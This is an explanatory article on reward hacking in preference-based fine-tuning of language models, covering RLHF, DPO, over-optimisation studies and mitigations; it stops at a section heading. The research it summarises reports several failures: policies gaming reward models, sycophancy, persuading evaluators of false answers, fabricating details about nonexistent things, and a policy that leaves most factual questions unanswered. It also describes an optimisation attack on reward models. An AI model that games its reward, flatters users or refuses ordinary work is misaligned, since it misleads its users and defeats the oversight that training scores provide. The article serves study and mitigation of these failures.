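# Reward hacking in preference-based fine-tuning: failure modes beyond length bias

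## What is reward hacking when a model learns from preferences?

Reward hacking occurs when training a model raises its score but worsens the quality the score is meant to measure. In language models, it can arise during preference-based fine-tuning, when developers train a model on pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. These judgements are an imperfect proxy for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or honesty. A model can therefore learn to produce answers that score well for reasons unrelated to their merit, such as being longer or agreeing with what the user already thinks.

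Preference fine-tuning grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one of three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on text, as Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions by imitating example answers. Preference fine-tuning shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves the model on tasks where a program can check the result. Developers who care mainly about checkable tasks often skip the preference stage, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training. But it is still in use, including in the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*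 (2026) puts OLMo 3's preference data at 260,000 pairs, 125,000 of them labeled by an AI judge.

### From comparisons to a policy

The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to the same prompt and a label that marks one as preferred (the chosen answer) over the other (the rejected answer). The label may come from a paid annotator, votes on a website or another language model. Developers like comparisons partly because they cost little. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that it is often easier to get people to compare two answers than to get experts to write good ones.

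To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), which is a single number, and that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

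Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%.

A reward model is a model that estimates r. Developers commonly build one by copying the language model and adding a final layer that outputs one number. They then adjust it until it makes the observed labels as likely as possible, which means minimising this loss, where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one:

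L(r) = −average over pairs of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a given prompt would not change the loss, so preference data cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

The next step is to change the language model itself. Researchers call the model under training the policy and write it π(y|x), because they treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reference model, π_ref, is the model as it stood before preference training. The usual objective is to maximise

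average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over answers that the policy itself generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The number β sets the price of moving, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. There is a good reason to charge that price. The reward model typically learned from answers like the reference model's, and its scores deserve most trust near there. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

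This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we call the right-hand side π_r, the objective for a single prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The policy does not affect β log Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible policy is π_r, which makes the divergence zero.

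The exponential in that formula can turn small errors in the reward into large errors in behaviour. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer by half a point. With β = 1, the optimal policy makes that answer about 1.6 times as likely, relative to the alternatives, as it should be. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 148. The scale of the rewards matters for the same reason. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, and that two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still lead to different policies.

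Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Developers instead use reinforcement learning to approach the optimum. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards the answers that scored well.

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the policy, through best-of-N sampling. The developer samples N answers to a prompt and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger N takes more compute and selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers that it overrates.

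### How DPO does without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims at the same objective but trains the policy on preference pairs directly. The derivation takes two steps. Begin with the exact solution above and solve it for the reward by taking logarithms:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Read this way round, the formula says that a policy reveals the reward for which it would be optimal. Now substitute it into the Bradley-Terry loss. That loss contains only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

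L(π) = −average over pairs of log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

The loss no longer contains the quantity that was impossible to compute. It depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to answers already in the dataset, so a developer can minimise it with ordinary gradient descent, without generating new text. The term β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order.

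### Proxy reward and true reward

In its plain sense, reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. The true reward is the quality the developer wants, and the proxy reward is the learned score that training raises, either a reward model's output or DPO's implicit reward. Reward hacking is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the two rewards the proxy gap and treats excess length, flattery of the user and several other faults as different ways of exploiting it.

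Reward hacking is easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas a model that hacks its reward may score very well on new prompts too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert attributes the problem to an imperfect metric. One of his examples is a policy that repeats rare tokens (words or word fragments) because they happen to raise the reward model's score.

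*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks some policy above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round. The paper illustrates this with a household robot and three rooms. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, so the proxy is hackable. If the owner had rewarded the robot for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal would be possible among fixed cleaning plans, even though the proxy would still leave out the kitchen.

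Few proxies pass this test. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can choose at random between actions, as language models do, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so rates all policies equally. No reward model trained on human judgements is likely to meet that standard. The definition can show that reward hacking is possible, but not whether it has happened.

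*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a less strict definition with two parts. First, a reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, which for a language model is the reference model. This excludes, for example, the true reward with its sign flipped. Second, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The paper's test on language models used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one in place of the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training on the proxy without any penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a well-chosen KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

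The threshold makes sense, since a developer whose policy has fallen below its starting point would have done better not to train, but it excludes losses that leave the policy above that point. If the true reward starts at 5, climbs to 8 and then sinks to 6 while the proxy keeps rising, Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, because 6 is still more than 5. Yet the last part of the training did harm. This is usually called over-optimisation, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured it for both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. For a catalogue of failures, the plain sense seems more useful than either formal definition because it includes this kind of loss.

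All of these definitions require observing the true reward, which nobody can do for open-ended answers. Experiments instead use a substitute, such as a larger reward model, a panel of people or a stronger language model acting as judge, each of which has its own biases.

The term "reward hacking" needs even more care with DPO. In RLHF the reward model is usually fixed before the policy starts to train, so one can watch its score go up while quality goes down. DPO has no separate score to watch, because its implicit reward is a function of the policy and changes with every update. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for methods of this type, although they found that quality declines in much the same way. With DPO, one can say that the policy fits the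 preference pairs better and better, by widening the gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected answers, while judges rate its answers lower and lower.

Length is the standard example of reward hacking in both settings. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on WebGPT, a set of questions with human-labelled answers, and the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained (27% and 53% on two other datasets). They also trained a policy without the reward model, rewarding only closeness to a longer target length. It beat the original model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model, though the judges were language models and may also have favoured longer answers. DPO tends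 to lengthen answers too. In *BA-DPO* (2026), which used human-labelled data, it made answers 96 tokens longer than the reference model's at half a billion parameters and 68 tokens longer at 8 billion. Developers have worked on this problem for years and have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found length-related errors in all five reward models they tested, but several of the newer ones favoured short answers and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

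### Where the errors come from

Length bias comes mainly from preference labels that favor longer answers even when they aren't better. Preference training can also fail because the data contains too little information about some answers, or because the training loss does not fully determine how the policy should behave. These three problems call for different remedies.

Scarce preference data can lead to reward hacking. Coverage means how often the data compares answers of a given kind, and for most kinds it is low or zero. Where coverage is low, chance can strongly affect which answers the data favors. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, point out that under the Bradley-Terry model an answer whose true reward is lower by 1 still wins about 27% of its comparisons. Over a thousand comparisons this does no damage, since the losses outnumber the wins by about the right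 amount. But if the dataset contains only one comparison, there is a 27% chance that it favors the worse answer. Training may then promote a bad answer or suppress a good one, which they call Type I and Type II reward hacking, respectively. Where coverage is zero, the learned reward is extrapolated from other answers.

Collecting more labels does not help when the labels are biased. If annotators tend to pick the more confident of two answers regardless of correctness, a dataset ten times as large will teach the reward model the same habit more precisely. Confidence is then a spurious feature, a property that raises an answer's proxy reward without making the answer better. Such features are hard to remove because they often accompany quality. A longer answer is sometimes more informative, and a confident writer is sometimes right. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many reward functions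 fit the same preference data, so the data alone may not show whether annotators were rewarding the substance or a feature that accompanied it.

The remaining source of error would exist even with plentiful, unbiased labels. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues show this with a prompt that has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The dataset contains two comparisons, one in which A beat B and one in which B beat A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability, whatever that probability is. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B is therefore optimal, but so is one that gives 1% to each and 98% to C, which nobody has judged. Real datasets leave far more room for such policies, since they contain a tiny fraction of the answers a model could write. In RLHF, a policy would at least incur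 an explicit KL penalty for moving so much probability to C. DPO's loss has no separate KL term, and which of the many optimal policies training reaches depends on details of the network and the optimiser.

These sources of error overlap. The problem with an answer like C, for example, comes from both a lack of data and a permissive loss. Still, if a developer could have every pair in the dataset labelled a million times, only the errors due to chance would disappear. The labellers' shared preference for long or confident answers would remain, and the model would still be free to move towards C until someone included C in a comparison.

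Beyond length bias, the failures that researchers have described are these:

- Training reaches answers unlike any in the preference data, and the reward model gives high scores to bad ones.
- A policy gets worse as DPO continues, although there is no separate reward model to exploit.
- Chosen answers become less probable while the training loss falls, which is known as likelihood displacement.
- A lucky label makes a poor, rarely compared answer look good, and training promotes it (Type I reward hacking).
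- An unlucky label makes a good, rarely compared answer look bad, and training demotes it (Type II reward hacking).
- The model endorses what the user says or implies even though it is wrong, which is known as sycophancy.
- Confident wording, attractive formatting or some other spurious feature earns reward without improving the answer.
- The model gets better at persuading evaluators that false answers are true.
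- A correction for one spurious feature drives the policy towards another.

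## What happens when training reaches answers the reward model never learned about?

A reward model will score any text, including out-of-distribution answers, meaning those unlike the answers in the preference data. These scores may be much too high or much too low. The errors do not cancel out, because reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling both favour high scores, so they mostly yield answers that the reward model overrates.

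Suppose 1 in 100 answers deserves a top score, and the reward model always gives it one. When the answers resemble its training data, the model also mistakenly gives top scores to 1 in 1,000 of the rest, so about 9% of its top scores are wrong. When the answers are unfamiliar, it mistakenly gives top scores to 1 in 20 of the rest. It still scores about 95% of the unfamiliar answers correctly, but about 83% of the top scores it gives them are wrong.

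### Measuring the decline with a gold reward model

Having people judge thousands of answers at every stage of training is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the policy's gold score.

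The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score well:

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The gold score starts at zero and is measured in standard deviations. The coefficient a determines the early gains, and b (which is unrelated to β) determines the later losses. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

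For best-of-N, the KL divergence is about log N − (N − 1)/N, so we can calculate the effect of any N. If, for example, a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 standard deviation above the start when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples. It is 0.95 with 1,000 samples and 0.66 with 60,000. It returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. In this example, a developer who samples somewhat too many answers mostly wastes computing power.

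Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to raise the gold score, and also to lower it, so the same KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Larger reward models were less vulnerable to over-optimisation, with b falling smoothly for both methods as the number of parameters grew. In the example above, halving b would double the peak gold score and move the peak from 4 nats to 16. More data also helped, though the researchers found no equally simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters raised the initial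 gold score and reduced the gain from optimisation, but the gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now several generations old, but later work has found the same basic pattern. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), for example, reproduced the rise and fall with a different family of models, and DPO shows a similar decline without a separate reward model.

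### Why the true reward falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. An answer with a proxy reward 4 points above the mean then has an expected true reward 2 points above the mean. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but answers with higher proxy rewards are still better on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to out-of-distribution answers. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

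Errors can also do more damage if extreme ones are fairly common. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and prove that a KL penalty does not guarantee improvement when the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not. Some policies then have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, yet are no better than it.

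Such a policy almost always acts like the reference model but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous error. Suppose the chance that the reference model writes an answer with an error above x is 1/x³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises average proxy reward by at least 1 point, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only about 0.013 nats. If the errors are ten times as large and a tenth as frequent, the gain is still at least 1 point and the divergence falls to about 0.002 nats. If the chance of an error above x were instead e^(−x), a light tail, a gain of 1 point would require a divergence of about 1 nat in either case.

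The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may never reach them. A developer can also rule them out by putting an upper limit on the reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and is independent of the error, and both have light tails.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which has light tails. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually high. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward, while its KL divergence from the original model would exceed 13 nats.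 These results are reassuring, but they come from two models from 2024 or earlier, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured should not happen. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent. In their example, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within 1 point of the average have an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but selecting for very high scores does not improve the answers. Nearly all of those scores belong to middling answers, because about 1 in 700 middling answers has an error above 6, while a true reward above 6 occurs about once in a billion answers.

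Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove related results in *Whether or Where?* for best-of-N when the true reward has upper and lower limits. If errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, increasing N keeps helping. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat thicker tails, the benefit levels off, and if they are heavy-tailed, quality eventually returns to that of a random answer. But if the errors are normal and vary most among the worst answers, a large enough N does worse than picking at random. This last case seems to fit the out-of-distribution explanation best, because reward models are probably least accurate on strange answers, many of which are bad.

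### Over-optimisation with current reward models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold reward model experiment with newer models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to measure how the gold score depends on the amount of training data, which Gao and colleagues had not established. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-N with N up to 8,192. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data helped less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

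Their theory also suggests that the KL divergence a developer allows during optimisation should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their model, doubling the data justifies at most about 0.7 nats more divergence, which for best-of-N sampling means at most doubling N. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human labels or by training a policy.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a milder pattern for reinforcement learning than Gao and colleagues had in 2022. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models of the same size, using two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the gold standard. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in the gold score. But the gold score mostly levelled off, ending at most 0.1 standard deviations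 below its peak. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs.

The plateau hid some bad behaviour. The training prompts rarely asked about things that do not exist, so the researchers tested the policies on about 300 invented studies, laws, novels and companies. Policies trained against a reward model built on Qwen made up details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 83% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) for the starting models. Policies trained against a reward model built on Llama made up details much less often, but they also stopped answering many ordinary factual questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The policy that started from Qwen left 67% of these questions unanswered, up from 10%, and the one that started from Llama left 98% unanswered, up from 21%. The average score on familiar prompts can therefore hold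 steady while a policy becomes nearly useless for a kind of question those prompts seldom include.

A KL penalty may also protect less well against a stronger search. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports an attack that optimises sequences of tokens directly against a reward model. The attack itself produced heavy-tailed rewards, and under a KL penalty the gold score rose sharply and then collapsed. The score was much steadier under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which can be set to penalise large increases in a rare answer's probability more heavily.

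The recent evidence on best-of-N is mixed. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With all three reward models they tried, including two small ones from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. Gui and colleagues looked for such declines in 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and found few, all in code generation. In a separate test with up to 256 answers per question, they found no statistically supported decline on GSM8K or the harder MATH-500, as long as the reward model received both the question and the answer.

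One reward model did fail when Gui and colleagues gave it the answer alone. On MATH-500, its accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell 6 percentage points by N = 256. The cause was more likely the unusual input format than the missing information, because the decline became too small to distinguish from chance when the researchers kept the usual format and only masked the question.

### Ensembles of reward models

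When one reward model overrates an answer, others that make different mistakes may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold reward model as Gao and colleagues did. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate human inconsistency.

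Best-of-N showed no over-optimisation with either of the two cautious rules, even at N = 12,500. Using the plain average still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, because one very high score can pull up an average. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

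In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences from human annotators. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about the answers that optimisation produced, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining therefore worked better. In one summarisation test with best-of-N, summaries chosen by these ensembles beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85% for single reward models.

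Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. Training an assistant for helpfulness turned about half of its answers into lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected answers in the data. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every model in the ensemble scored these changes favourably. The models' scores tend to differ on borderline cases that resemble their training data, but far from that data all of the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and the ensemble will then not penalise the error.

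The type of experiment probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. When a gold model supplies the labels, they are correct by definition, so the experiment cannot reveal flaws that come from the labels. The evaluator also matters. Eisenstein and colleagues first measured quality with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. They found more reward hacking when they then used a general language model that had not seen this data.

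Ensembles also take more compute, since an ensemble of five requires five reward models. *Scalable Ensembling* found that one model with three output layers did about as well as three separate models. But these outputs share nearly all of their network, so they may be even more likely to make the same errors.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another kind of pessimism tries to detect unfamiliar answers and lowers their scores. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows why this might be worthwhile. It proves that, in the worst case, best-of-N can suffer a large loss even when the reward model's average error is small, and that the possible loss grows with N. For example, suppose the reference model writes a certain bad answer about once in N samples, and the reward model overrates it so badly that it always gets the highest score. The answer is too rare to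 affect the average error much, but best-of-N will return it about 63% of the time. If the typical (root-mean-square) error is ε, the loss can grow in proportion to ε√N until it reaches a ceiling.

Huang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. An answer's weight grows exponentially with its score under a KL penalty, but only roughly in proportion to its score under the χ² penalty. According to Yu and colleagues, this stops quality from falling as N grows, but the method is so conservative that it seldom beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

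Yu and colleagues penalise each unfamiliar answer separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity, using answers that the language model wrote to GSM8K training questions. The network predicts well for answers like these and badly for unusual ones, so its prediction error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward and picks the answer with the highest result. The researchers tested it with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. At N = 512, these were the accuracies:

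| How the method chose an answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Smallest penalty, ignoring reward | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The paper's 15.5% improvement on GSM8K is a relative figure that compares the new method's best accuracy at any N with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. The gain is 9.6 percentage points when both use N = 512, and 3.3 points when each uses its own best N.

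The last row of the table is harder to interpret. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard (a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks), the method worked better when it ignored the reward model, so the penalty was mainly limiting the damage the reward model did. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong, but it also lacked the required final line, and the penalty counted that omission as unfamiliar. An excellent but unconventional answer could lose points in the same way.

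A fixed level of caution is unlikely to suit every prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts it according to the scores of the sampled answers. The method behaves much like best-of-N when few answers score close to the maximum, and becomes more cautious when many do. It did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the top answers are good. Gui and colleagues instead use a set of answers whose correctness is known, check whether the highest-scoring ones are worse than average, and limit N if they are. This check predicted fairly well where a limit would help on new data, though ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well.

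Researchers can also build pessimism into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes further training that makes a reward model more conservative. Policies trained against this model did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas policies trained against the original reward model did better with the penalty.

### Collecting new judgements during training

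Developers can also have people judge the new kinds of answers as they appear and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much k rounds of this would help. If a and b stay the same in every round, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues also reports diminishing returns from repeated retraining.

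A less resource-intensive option is to check a random sample of answers during training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward for a small share of answers and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had scored the answer much too high. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. When the researchers raised the share of checked answers from 2% to 20% and cut the penalty to a tenth of its size, the policy's win rate rose by about 4 percentage points. Checking the most suspicious answers was no more efficient than checking at random, and it may have been easier to evade, since slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold when a fixed threshold triggered the checks.

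## Can a model exploit its training signal when there is no reward model?

A policy trained with DPO can get worse even without a separate reward model to exploit. One reason, as the example with answers A, B and C showed, is that DPO's loss does not determine how much probability the policy gives to answers that nobody compared.

### What DPO's loss leaves open

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains a single pair, in which y₁ beat y₂. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ the same probability, the reference probabilities cancel and the loss is

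log(1 + (π(y₂) / π(y₁))^β)

These two policies have the same loss:

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly y₁ | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.489 |
| Mostly y₃ | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.489 |

In both policies y₁ is 100 times as likely as y₂, and the loss depends only on that ratio. But one policy usually gives y₁, the answer people preferred, while the other gives y₃ about 90% of the time. The data contain no information about y₃, which could be excellent or gibberish.

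The problem can therefore arise without contradictory labels like those for A and B. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes all the policies that minimise DPO's loss. Starting from any such policy, we can multiply the probabilities of all the compared answers to a prompt by the same factor, such as 0.1, and distribute the freed probability among the other answers in any way. The new policy also minimises the loss.

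Rafailov and colleagues make the same point with linear algebra in their 2024 study of over-optimisation without a reward model. Each preference pair constrains the difference between two log-probabilities, so a dataset of 92,000 pairs imposes at most 92,000 constraints. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10²³⁵ possible 50-token answers.

### Does PPO rule out the bad solutions?

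Xu, Fu and colleagues argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) that PPO can fail in fewer ways than DPO. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, for a given preference dataset, the policies PPO can find are a proper subset of those that minimise DPO's loss.

If a reward model r fits the preference pairs as well as possible and PPO finds the exact optimal policy for r, that policy also minimizes DPO's loss. The policy's implicit reward differs from r only by a constant for each prompt, which cancels in every comparison, so its DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. This holds even for policies that exploit errors in the reward model, so leaving out the reward model does not remove those solutions.

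Xu and colleagues show that DPO has solutions that PPO doesn't, using three answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In the only preference pair, y₁ beats y₂. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy never gives y₂, so one solution is (0.1, 0, 0.9). PPO cannot find this policy because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, which leaves y₃ at zero. PPO's solution is (1, 0, 0).

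This strict separation depends on some answer having zero probability. Language models ordinarily compute probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token, and therefore every answer, a probability above zero. In that case, any DPO solution is also the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. If a reward model learned that reward, which fits the pairs equally well, PPO would optimize toward the same policy.

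For example, suppose the reference probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and β = 0.1. The policy that gives y₃ about 90% of the time is optimal if their rewards are −0.15, −0.61 and 0.22. PPO would optimize toward this policy if a reward model scored y₃ only 0.37 points above y₁. If the reward model placed y₃ halfway between y₁ and y₂, with the same gap between those two, the optimal policy would give y₃ only about 2% of the time.

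*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection. The counterexample lets DPO's implicit reward be arbitrarily wrong and assumes that y₁ always beats y₂, which the Bradley-Terry model allows only if their rewards differ by an infinite amount. The paper gives a version without these assumptions. Suppose the implicit reward is almost exactly right for y₁ and y₂ but slightly too low for both. Their probabilities then add up to slightly less than one, and the remainder has to go to y₃. Since the reference model never writes y₃, even this small remainder makes the KL divergence infinite.

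Their version also needs a reference probability of zero, and they acknowledge that PPO would fail the same way if the reward model could give y₃ an unlimited score. In practice, developers usually clip or normalise rewards. If all scores lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β. DPO's implicit reward has no comparable limit. However, the bound on KL divergence is loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it is 20 nats, far beyond the point where quality peaked in many of the experiments with explicit reward models.

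The argument is more realistic if the reference probability is tiny rather than zero. Suppose the reference model would write a piece of gibberish with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, and training moves 90% of the policy's probability to it. The KL divergence is then about 103 nats. With β = 0.1, the RLHF objective subtracts about 10 points of reward for this shift, whereas DPO's loss may not change at all. The shift can therefore improve the RLHF objective only if the reward model overrates the gibberish enormously.

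PPO can apply this penalty because the gibberish would appear among the answers it samples during training. DPO never samples from the policy, so it cannot correct the change.

### Which solution does training reach?

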